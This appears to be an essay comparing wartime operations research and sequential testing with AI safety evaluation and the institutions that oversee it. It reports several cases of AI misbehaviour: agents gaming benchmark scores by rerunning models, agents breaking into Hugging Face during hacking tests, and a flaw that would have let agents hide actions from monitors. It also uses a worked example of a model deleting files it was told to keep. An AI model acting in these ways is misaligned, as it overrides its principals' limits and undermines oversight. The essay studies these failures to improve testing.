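Bomber Command, which attacked Germany mostly at night, often disregarded its own analysts, according to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who joined them in 1943. Dyson later wrote that about a quarter of the men escaped from older British night bombers that were shot down, but only about 15% escaped from the newer Lancaster. A colleague blamed the Lancaster's narrow escape hatch and spent two years pressing for a wider one, which came too late for most crews. Dyson also blamed the analysts, who failed to work out that German fighters were attacking from below with guns that fired upwards.

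The most famous dispute was about a calculation. In March 1942 Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, estimated how many Germans bombing could make homeless by the middle of 1943. He expected 10,000 new heavy bombers, each of which would drop about three tons on each of 14 missions before it was lost. Raids on British cities suggested that a ton of bombs made 100 to 200 people homeless. If half the bombs hit built-up areas, the total would be

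10,000 × 14 × 3 × 0.5 × (100 to 200) = 21 to 42 million people.

Lindemann concluded that bombing could drive most of the roughly 22 million inhabitants of Germany's 58 largest towns from their homes. Blackett thought this estimate was about six times too high, and Henry Tizard, a government scientist who had championed radar, thought it was five times too high. C. P. Snow, whose 1960 lectures made the quarrel famous, said that surveys after the war found it was about ten times too high.

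Lindemann's arithmetic was no cruder than Morse and Kimball's, but errors in his inputs could distort the result much more. If he overestimated the number of bombers by a factor of 1.5, and both the number of hits and the number of people made homeless per ton by a factor of two, his forecast would be six times too high. When analysts compare two patrol routes or two depth settings, many such errors affect both options and cancel out. Commanders could also test a new depth setting in the next attacks, but they could test Lindemann's forecast only by building the bombers.

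Lindemann replied to Tizard that he had meant only to show that such a force could do a great deal of damage. Britain also had few other ways to attack Germany in 1942. The Air Ministry had already ordered attacks on German cities in February, so Lindemann's paper probably strengthened an existing policy.

The policy affected the war at sea because both campaigns needed the same long-range aircraft. Walton reports that Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, at first refused to release 55 bombers for patrols over the Bay of Biscay, but agreed after analysts predicted that the patrols would destroy 20% to 25% of the U-boats leaving the French ports. Some commanders disliked such forecasts. Weapons and Warfare quotes John Slessor, who led Coastal Command in 1943, objecting to "strategy by slide rule" and arguing that no formula could capture leadership, morale, courage and skill.

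### Who wrote the histories?

Much of the record comes from the people whose work it describes. Morse and Kimball say in their preface that they drew mainly on their own group. Walton's account relies heavily on a history by Conrad Waddington, who helped lead Coastal Command's analysts. Dyson was a participant too, though a disillusioned one. The record is also selective. Morse and Kimball note that secrecy will keep many instructive cases out of print, and advice that a commander ignored is easy to forget because it has no result to report.

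The convoy tables are more trustworthy than the stories of success because anyone can recalculate the losses per ship. It is much harder to show that the analysts' advice reduced losses. The Naval Submarine League's review reports a dramatic reduction after Blackett's recommendation, but Lloyd and colleagues attribute the Allied victory of May 1943, when the Germans lost 42 U-boats, to years of gradual improvement in escorts, weapons, sensors, training and air cover.

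Historians disagree about how close the Allies came to losing. According to the official history, the Admiralty considered abandoning convoys after heavy losses in March 1943, but Lloyd and colleagues found no sign of this in the minutes of the cabinet committee on U-boats. If there was no crisis, the analysts' advice may have shortened the campaign, but it is less likely to have saved Britain from defeat.

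## How does sequential analysis allow a test to stop early?

The US Navy tested new ammunition by firing thousands of rounds on a range. In 1943 statisticians at Columbia University worked out how to shorten such tests without making them less reliable. Their method, sequential analysis, lets a tester check the evidence after each observation and stop once it crosses a boundary set in advance.

### The question from the Navy

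The Statistical Research Group worked at Columbia from 1942 to 1945. Its members included Abraham Wald, who had lost his academic post in Austria because he was Jewish, and the economist Milton Friedman. About 30 young women, mostly mathematics graduates, did the computing. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, a historian's account, describes one of the group's first problems, which was to decide whether a fighter attacking a bomber from behind should carry eight .50-calibre guns or four 20 mm guns. Nobody knew how vulnerable bombers were, so the group tried five assumptions. The .50-calibre guns were better under four of them and the 20 mm guns under the fifth. The military still didn't know which guns to choose, but it now knew that measuring the bombers' vulnerability would settle the question.

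Sequential analysis began with Captain Garret Schuyler of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin et al., 2020) reports that he was trying to calculate the chance that anti-aircraft fire would hit a dive bomber heading straight for the gun, and wanted a rule, fixed beforehand, for ending the experiment early. The group's director, W. Allen Wallis, explained why in a letter quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist. An experienced officer could often see after a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that a new design was much better or much worse than hoped, which made the rest of the firing a waste.

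Inspectors already cut some tests short. If they were to reject a batch when five of 1,000 shells failed, they could stop at the fifth failure because the result was settled. But they also stopped when a batch was doing very well or very badly and the result was not yet certain, and the Navy wanted to know whether that was legitimate. Most statistical theory at the time assumed a fixed number of observations, although two engineers had proposed in 1929 that inspectors test a small sample first and a second one only in borderline cases.

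Wallis and Friedman made some progress, then decided the idea was too important to the war to leave to people with their limited mathematics. They took it to Wald, who was unenthusiastic. The next day he phoned to say that the idea was logical, but that he expected such tests to be less powerful than current ones. The day after that, he phoned again to say that such tests did exist and were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them.

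Wald set out the theory in a report dated September 1943, which the government restricted. Wojton and colleagues quote his explanation that the National Defense Research Committee, part of OSRD, wanted to keep the method "out of the reach of the enemy" for a time because the savings were large enough and it was simple enough to use. Wald published the theory in 1945 as *Sequential tests of statistical hypotheses*, which a government catalogue lists as "No longer restricted".

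British statisticians were working on the same problem. George Barnard, who led a research group at the Ministry of Supply, summarised their results in 1946. According to an article from the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, Alan Turing had used a form of sequential analysis even earlier to break German codes, but the details stayed secret for decades.

Wald is more famous for his study of damaged aircraft. In the popular story, the air force wanted to add armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes, and Wald told it to protect the engines instead, because planes hit there had not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, compares this story with Wald's eight surviving memoranda, which contain no advice about armour. Five estimate a plane's chance of surviving a given number of hits, and one estimates how vulnerable its different parts are. In one example, 380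 of 400 planes return, 320 without a hit and 60 with one to five hits each. If every hit is equally dangerous and only hits bring planes down, each hit has about a 15% chance of destroying the plane. Wald could calculate this without seeing any of the 20 lost planes. The story has some support, because Wallis wrote in 1980 that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald allowed for the missing planes. But there is no evidence for the dramatic confrontation. Analysts used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars, according to the Center for Naval Analyses, which published Wald's memoranda (1980).

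### Wald's test

Suppose an AI model deletes files it was told to keep in either 1% or 5% of runs, and a developer wants to know which. Let α be the chance of concluding that the rate is 5% when it is 1% (a type I error), and β the chance of concluding that it is 1% when it is 5% (a type II error). The developer accepts a 5% chance of each error.

After every run, the tester calculates how much likelier the results so far would be at a rate of 5% than at 1%. This number, the likelihood ratio, starts at 1. A bad run is five times as likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.05/0.01 = 5. A clean run is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Multiplying is correct only if the runs are independent, meaning that one run's result doesn't affect the chances in the next.

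The tester stops when the ratio reaches an upper boundary A or a lower boundary B. Any series of runs that ends at A is at least A times as likely at 5% as at 1%. Adding up all such series gives the total chance of concluding 5%, which should be 1 − β if the rate is 5% and α if it is 1%. So

1 − β ≥ A × α, and A can be at most (1 − β)/α.

Any series that ends at B is at most B times as likely at 5% as at 1%, so

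β ≤ B × (1 − α), and B must be at least β/(1 − α).

Wald set the boundaries at these limits. With both error rates at 5%, the tester accepts the 5% hypothesis when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the 1% hypothesis when it falls to 0.05/0.95 = 1/19.

Seventy-two consecutive clean runs are enough to conclude that the rate of bad runs is 1%, because each clean run multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.9596, and 72 of them bring it just under 1/19. Two bad runs within the first eight are enough to conclude that the rate is 5%, because each bad run multiplies the ratio by 5, and 5 × 5 × 0.9596⁶ is 19.5, which is above the threshold of 19. One bad run alone is never enough to conclude 5%, but it cancels the evidence of 39 clean runs.

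| Bad runs so far | Conclude 5% if the latest bad run came by | Conclude 1% after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 runs |
| 1 | – | 112 runs |
| 2 | run 8 | 152 runs |
| 3 | run 48 | 192 runs |
| 4 | run 88 | 232 runs |

A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs 181 runs, and the tester concludes that the rate of bad runs is 5% if five or more are bad. A tester who stopped at the fifth bad run would need just under 100 runs on average if the rate were 5%, but nearly all 181 if it were 1%.

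Adding up the possible outcomes of Wald's test gives these averages:

| True rate | Average number of runs | Chance of concluding 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 113 | 3% |
| 2.5% | 156 | 46% |
| 5% | 79 | 95% |

The saving is 38% if the rate is 1% and 56% if it is 5%. In the textbook case of measurements that follow a bell curve, it is about half when both error rates are 5%. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, if one of the two hypotheses is true.

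In the middle row, the true rate is 2.5%, which matches neither hypothesis. The evidence doesn't drift toward either one, the test is about equally likely to reach either conclusion, and nearly a third of tests go beyond 181 runs. Wojton and colleagues cite an American military handbook that tells planners to budget for the longest test they would allow rather than the expected length.

Stopping early also gives a poor estimate of the rate. A tester who stops after two bad runs in eight has observed a rate of 25%, though the test only showed that 5% fits much better than 1%. Similarly, the small drug trials that reached significance exaggerated the drugs' benefits because luck had helped them reach it.

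### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A tester needs special boundaries because running an ordinary significance test after every batch, and stopping when the result passes the 5% threshold, raises the risk of a false alarm. Each look is another chance for luck to produce one, as in a living review that repeatedly pools its trials. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false alarm is certain if there is no limit on the number of looks.

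More data does not cure the problem, because an ordinary test compares the result with the amount of luck expected at that sample size. After 1,000 runs, nine tenths of the data are new since run 100, so the comparison is largely a new chance for a false positive, and the same is true at run 10,000. A tester who keeps checking indefinitely will eventually get a false positive.

Wald's ratio behaves differently, which is easiest to see by treating it as a bet. A bettor starts with $1 and bets that the model's rate is 5%. Each bad run multiplies the money by 5, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.96. If the rate is really 1%, the average result of a bet is

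0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1,

so the bettor neither gains nor loses on average, however long the game lasts. If more than one such bettor in 19 ever reached $19 and stopped there, the average would exceed $1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1/19, or 5.3%, even if the tester looks after every run forever.

Statisticians have since extended this argument to much more general tests. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of the past decade of statistical practice, explains that the bettor's winnings, called an e-value, measure the evidence against a hypothesis under which the game would be fair. Tests built this way are "anytime-valid", meaning that their error guarantees hold no matter when the tester looks at the data or why they stop. The threshold for a 5% risk of a false alarm is 1/0.05, or $20.

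### From ammunition to patients

Casselman writes that thousands of wartime factories used sequential analysis, apparently with great success. Doctors found it harder to apply one observation at a time, because it can take weeks to learn whether a patient has survived. In the 1970s statisticians therefore designed group sequential tests, which check the data after each batch of patients.

These designs differ in how they spread the risk of a false alarm. With five checks and a total risk of 5%, Stuart Pocock's rule (1977) sets the threshold for stopping at 2.41 standard errors every time. The O'Brien–Fleming rule (1979) starts at 4.56 and falls gradually to 2.04 at the last check, so it rarely stops a trial early, but its final threshold is only slightly higher than it would be without the earlier checks. RECOVERY's committee used a strict threshold of 3 to 3.5 standard errors throughout.

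Military testers, for whom Wald invented the method, have used it less. Wojton and colleagues found that it was underused in recent American defence testing, partly because officials write a fixed number of test runs into the plan early on. Scoring a test can also take longer than the gap before the next one, and people may disagree about the score. Slow and disputed scoring can be obstacles in AI testing too. A program can check in a second whether a model deleted a file, but if people have to read long transcripts to judge whether it deceived anyone, hundreds of further runs may finish before they decide.

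### Stopping AI evaluations early

The method is useful to AI developers because their tests are expensive. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an evaluation with 200 tasks, 1,000 questions per task and five attempts at each question, which takes a million calls to a single model. One task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, borrowed Pocock's rule from clinical trials. Using the records of 206 models that answer questions about images, they simulated stopping each evaluation once the score's margin of error narrowed to 2.5 points either way. This saved 80% of the cost. Stopping when more data barely improved the precision saved 44% and lost 0.13 points of precision. They did not correct for comparing many models with one another. The 206 models form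 21,115 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, a 5% risk of a false difference in each pair would produce about a thousand false differences.

Pilditch's free software, optstop, stops testing a question or a whole task when the estimate is precise enough. In nine experiments it cut 57% to 97% of the planned 2,000 or so trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. A change of that size is trivial for a maths score of 50%, but too large for a developer measuring a dangerous behaviour that occurs 1% of the time. The user decides how narrow the interval for the true rate must be before testing stops. The experiments required a width of less than 5 points, so an interval from 0.5% to 5% would pass. As a safeguard for low rates, the software requires five times the precision when the estimate is below 1%. None of the nine main experiments triggered this safeguard,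 because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time, so Pilditch tested it separately.

Other researchers aim for guarantees that hold under any stopping rule. The usual confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, replace it with a "confidence sequence", a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true score. They also tried to use the records of earlier models to choose the most informative question next, but on some datasets picking questions at random worked better.

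The freedom to stop at any time can be costly. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule for certifying that a model breaks a requirement less often than some limit. After n answers, the margin of error is

r = √[ln(2 × log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n)],

where δ is the accepted risk of error and ln is the natural logarithm. With δ and the limit both at 5%, a model that never breaks the requirement needs 1,222 answers to pass. Wald's test reached its verdict after 72. The two tests answer different questions, since Wald's only chooses between two rates named beforehand. But most of the difference arises because this formula allows for as much luck as in a series of coin tosses, and rare events vary far less than that.

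Tests can be very short when the fault is large. Zhou and colleagues consider an auditor who looks for a type of question on which a model performs badly, choosing each question after seeing the previous answers. If the model does well enough on every type, each bet against it breaks even or loses on average, so the auditor can follow hunches without raising the risk of a false alarm. Some of their audits reached a conclusion after 20 answers. Suppose the standard is 90% correct and the model gets only half of some type right. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a right one by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, so the auditor typically passes $20 in fewer than ten questions. Morse and Kimball's advice to look for factors of three also worked because large differences show up in few observations.

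Passing such an audit proves less than failing it. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass means the model is sound only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any fault that exists, and they warn against using weak auditors to support general claims of safety. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies a betting test to the chance of kinds of failure that testers have not yet seen. Its guarantee holds only if no good output is mistaken for a new kind of failure, so someone should check every flagged output before counting it. The same check makes sense in Wald's test, where one wrong flag cancels the evidence from 39 clean runs.

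An AI auditor that tests a model for many suspected behaviours is likely to report some that aren't real, just as trials of many useless drugs produce a few false positives. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) addresses this by limiting the expected share of reported findings that are false. *E-valuator* (2025) uses sequential tests to judge, while an AI agent is still working, whether it is going wrong, based on the scores a checking program gives its successive steps.

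*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a result from the 1990s that demonstrating very small failure rates takes very many trials, and none of these methods avoids this. If the two candidate rates in the file-deletion example were 0.01% and 0.05%, a model would need about 7,400 clean runs in a row instead of 72.

### Runs that are not independent

Wald's calculation treats 72 clean runs as 72 independent pieces of evidence, which can be badly wrong when evaluators repeat the same prompts, as they often do. Suppose a model deletes files whenever it gets one of the 5% of prompts that confuse it, and never otherwise. If a tester runs nine prompts eight times each, the chance that all nine are harmless is 0.95⁹, or 63%, so the tester will probably see 72 clean runs and conclude that the rate is 1%. If the runs had been independent, a model with a 5% rate would have passed only 2.5% of the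 time.

Repeating a prompt can be useful because a model can respond differently each time, and Pilditch's software estimates the variation within prompts and between them separately. For Wald's test, the simplest remedy is to draw a new prompt at random from a large pool for each run. Runs also stop being comparable if the developer updates the model during the test or a fault in the test environment affects a whole batch.

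The order of the questions also matters, because if the easy ones come first, the early evidence will favour the model and the tester may stop before reaching the hard ones. Pilditch recommends shuffling the questions, which the institute's evaluation software can do but doesn't do by default. Even with shuffling and a new prompt each time, the result applies only to the kinds of prompt in the pool.

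## Which of these methods does AI safety research already use?

AI evaluators can use sequential analysis almost unchanged, because the same mathematics applies to testing prompts and testing artillery shells. Other emergency methods have only rough counterparts so far. Researchers have started to test many training methods under one protocol, companies are letting outside evaluators into their offices, and a British fund is backing 60 projects at once. AI safety researchers mostly publish their findings as preprints and posts, even when there is no emergency.

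### How findings appear and who checks them

AI safety researchers publish mainly on the preprint server arXiv, on company websites, on LessWrong and in system cards. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains why many of them skip peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told the magazine that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere. Reviewing is also unpaid, and so many academics now use ChatGPT to do it that ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned the practice. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoid the usual venues, they have tended to answer that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write such papers, or that they are too busy.

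LessWrong readers often respond to a post in detail within hours, as they did to Chan's essay, but most of them are insiders. Writers can join the Alignment Forum, the site's more selective offshoot, only after existing members trust them. The magazine Transformer describes how researchers, funders and company staff in the field often live, work and socialise together in a few cities, and warns that such a group can mistake its shared opinions for facts. The magazine has a stake in this too, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI.

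One group of researchers has criticised studies of scheming, in which an AI model secretly works against its developers, by comparing them with the ape language research of 50 years ago. They worry that people who already fear rogue AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

Company staff face a different filter. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than accuracy. People therefore avoided projects they might not be able to publish. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but if they are right, its published work has the same problem as a set of drug trials that leaves out unfavourable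 ones. Outsiders can't correct for that without knowing what the company held back.

System cards have become an important place to publish safety research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) notes that OpenAI's cards run to about 60 pages and contain a large part of its public safety work. A card comes out with the model, so people start using the model before outsiders can examine the evidence. RECOVERY's press statement on dexamethasone also came out before outsiders could examine the evidence, but that gap lasted no more than a week.

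Organised replication has made less progress. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of project proposals from the Institute for Progress, proposes a "Replication Engine" that would repeat experiments automatically, but this was only a plan for science in general. Neither is a permanent programme for repeating important safety results. Such a programme would catch errors that no volunteer happens to look for.

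### One protocol for 1,601 methods

A project from Anthropic's fellowship programme comes closest to a platform trial. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten known faults in AI models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). The preprint has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

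The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and some training data, and trained a weaker model for about 30 minutes. The agent then received a score on public benchmarks for the fault. A method that damaged the model's general ability too much could not win. The agents shared their results on a forum and tried again, producing 1,601 methods across all the runs.

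The researchers used the same outcome measures for every method aimed at a given model fault, and compared all the methods with the same untreated model. Sharing the measures and the control group avoided two weaknesses of the early COVID-19 trials.

But picking the best of so many methods exaggerates its benefit. The agents tried an average of about 160 methods per fault. If luck typically moved a score by two points, the best of 160 methods that did nothing would still look about five points better than the untreated model. To check for this, the researchers retested the winning methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations with an automated auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements held up.

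The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same model, hoping to get a higher score by luck. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its fault, and its method already worked without the cheating. The count leaves out any cheating that the monitoring program missed, so it has the same weakness as an uncorrected count from an AI judge.

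The team also asked 28 researchers for ideas. Each had at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the fault in question, and could spend up to eight hours designing a method. The agents outscored the best human idea on all seven faults the humans worked on, typically within one working day. The comparison favored the agents, because they could revise their methods against the score many times and the humans had one attempt. But starting the agents from human ideas didn't help, across 30 runs with such ideas and 30 without.

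In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 selected that attempt using the same audit, so part of the 65% may be luck.

The RECOVERY trial counted deaths, the outcome patients and doctors cared about. Anthropic's study used benchmarks, which only stand in for how a model behaves in use, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training. The study also had no equivalent of an independent committee. A Claude model did the research and decided which suspicious attempts counted as cheating. Anthropic has published the test software, so other groups can at least repeat the work.

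The method also works only on faults that people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on vaguer questions could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI model is trying to sabotage it.

### Outside evaluators

For some years, companies have asked outside groups to test models, often shortly before release. In the summer of 2026, one of these groups, METR, investigated an accident. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They arrived at OpenAI on 29 July for two days and returned twice in August after questioning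 the data, spending six days on site in total. They published the report on 26 August, four weeks after their first visit, which is about as long as the Johns Hopkins compendium took to publish its review of a single paper.

The investigators got much more access than the auditors whom Surgisphere turned away. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. There was so much material that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

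OpenAI still set the limits of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out earlier incidents in training, a breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, although METR states that every important redaction is noted in the report. The investigators also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

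In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September and promised evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of the month six companies signed a White House accord that includes work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes these steps as voluntary.

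Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its findings. Anthropic's evaluators also include the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

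OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* came out on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge, and named the four organisations taking part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

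In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners but concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge.

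Employees may also be reluctant to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

RECOVERY's data monitoring committee was in a stronger position than any of these evaluators, because it knew more about the results than the people running the trial. At an AI company, the insiders know more than the evaluators, and Anthropic says it aims to close that gap. The committee also had a standard for advising an early stop, whereas the embedded evaluators investigate and report, and the company decides what to do next. Apollo did secure the right to describe its working conditions and limits in public, so readers will be able to judge how far to trust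 a reassuring report.

### Summaries of the field

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advisers from about 30 countries, resembles a living review. Its full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because a yearly report was too slow. It states disagreements openly, which the *Lancet* letter on the virus's origin did not do. On the risk that people lose control of AI, the 2025 edition reported that some experts find it implausible, some find it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

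But the report can't pool results as the *BMJ* review of COVID-19 drugs did, because AI studies seldom measure the same outcome in the same way. It carefully describes the evidence instead of giving a combined estimate of how well a safeguard works.

Arb Research covers the technical literature in more detail. For its third annual review, it processed every alignment paper on arXiv and every post on the Alignment Forum, and arranged about 800 links by research agenda, with the main criticisms of many of them. The review also records failed ideas, which journals often neglect. The reviewers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. That is enough time to find a paper and its critics, but it leaves little for the double-checking that takes up most of a living review.

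### Many projects at once

Warp Speed backed six vaccines so that it could still succeed if one failed. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project spreads its funding more widely. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped the applicants improve their plans, and funded 60. The projects include the non-profit LawZero's attempt to build an AI system with as little agency as possible, work by economists on rules and incentives for AI systems, and a way of making the outcome of training more predictable. The fund opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

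This variety matters because similar methods can fail for the same reason. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study tried much less varied methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. If that family has a hidden flaw, hundreds of attempts share it, just as six vaccines built on one technology would share its flaws. When the researchers limited the agents to ideas that a judge model rated as novel, the winning method did much better than before on power seeking in the automated audits, but worse on sycophancy.

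The British fund's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which gives the company's grant as $7.5 million. The fund is therefore about one five-hundredth the size of Warp Speed's $18 billion. The equivalent of Warp Speed's at-risk investment would be paying engineers to adapt a promising alignment method to a company's largest models while other researchers were still testing it.

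People who call for a "Warp Speed for AI" may want faster progress in AI capabilities rather than in safety. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposed that the US government set targets, coordinate computing power and protect companies from spies. His goal was an automated researcher that compresses ten years of AI progress into one, and he was certain that the right effort could build one within a year. If it worked, this programme would bring forward the deadline that safety researchers are worried about.

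Proposals aimed at safety tend not to use the name. IFP lists its security projects separately from its projects to speed up science. One of the security projects would have the Department of Defense organise teams to attack and defend American models to find hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wants federal support for research on AI reliability and security, partly on commercial grounds, because only 32% of Americans trust AI.

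## Where do the pandemic and wartime comparisons fail for AI safety?

In 2020 an alignment researcher asked what the pandemic suggested about a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy over several years instead of suddenly. Slow takeoff is usually defined as world output doubling over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This should give institutions time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. The researcher pointed out that governments had the same advantages in the pandemic. They could learn from SARS, and they had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China. Most Western countries did not use that month to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing, and in March people were still comparing the virus to flu.

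One reader replied with three differences. The pandemic brought new problems, such as broken supply chains, whereas the causes of misalignment would probably stay much the same as AI grew more powerful. Governments took about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if they had years to respond to AI. Developers could choose not to build a dangerous system, an option nobody had with the virus. Another participant objected that regulators had obstructed testing and hospitals had put off reusing masks, and that anyone could have foreseen both problems. The reader conceded that point but stood by the other two differences.

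Someone else thought the pandemic was more like a sudden AI takeoff, because the virus appeared without warning, while AI would do a lot of visible work before it became dangerous. The original researcher doubted that seeing this work would alarm people. A person with a home robot might decide that worries about AI were overblown because the robot had never tried to take over the world.

This exchange was mostly about whether governments would respond in time. The participants barely discussed several differences that determine whether the research methods of the pandemic and the war would work on AI.

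### No count of deaths

RECOVERY needed only a one-page form because its main outcome was death, and doctors everywhere agree on what that is. AI developers have no comparable outcome that shows a model to be safe. They are closer to agreeing on how to measure capability. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that companies set shared thresholds using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two words that actually came next, its perplexity on them would be

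1 / √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4,

as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower number means better prediction. Companies divide text into pieces differently, so they would have to adjust for that, and a model that had seen the test text in training would score too well. These are ordinary technical problems.

Perplexity shows how capable a model is, but not whether it is safe. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on "monitorability", meaning whether people can reliably follow what a model is doing, but its proposal gives no scale for it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, but thinks disputes over this kind of judgement are unavoidable given the current state of the science of risk assessment.

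The best reply is that researchers can count failures even if they can't measure safety. Whether an agent broke into somebody's computer, for example, has a definite answer. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But such counts include only the failures that someone detects. The same article reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The RECOVERY trial could check its deaths against national records, but nobody keeps an independent register of what AI agents do.

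The lack of an agreed outcome in AI safety is most damaging to platform trials and pooled analyses, which need every team to measure the same thing. It matters less for sequential tests, which need only a clear event such as a deleted file. Researchers therefore have reason to be more careful in their claims and to agree quickly on a few crude outcomes. The early COVID-19 trials showed how hard it is to agree on outcomes once hundreds of teams have started.

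### Methods still being invented

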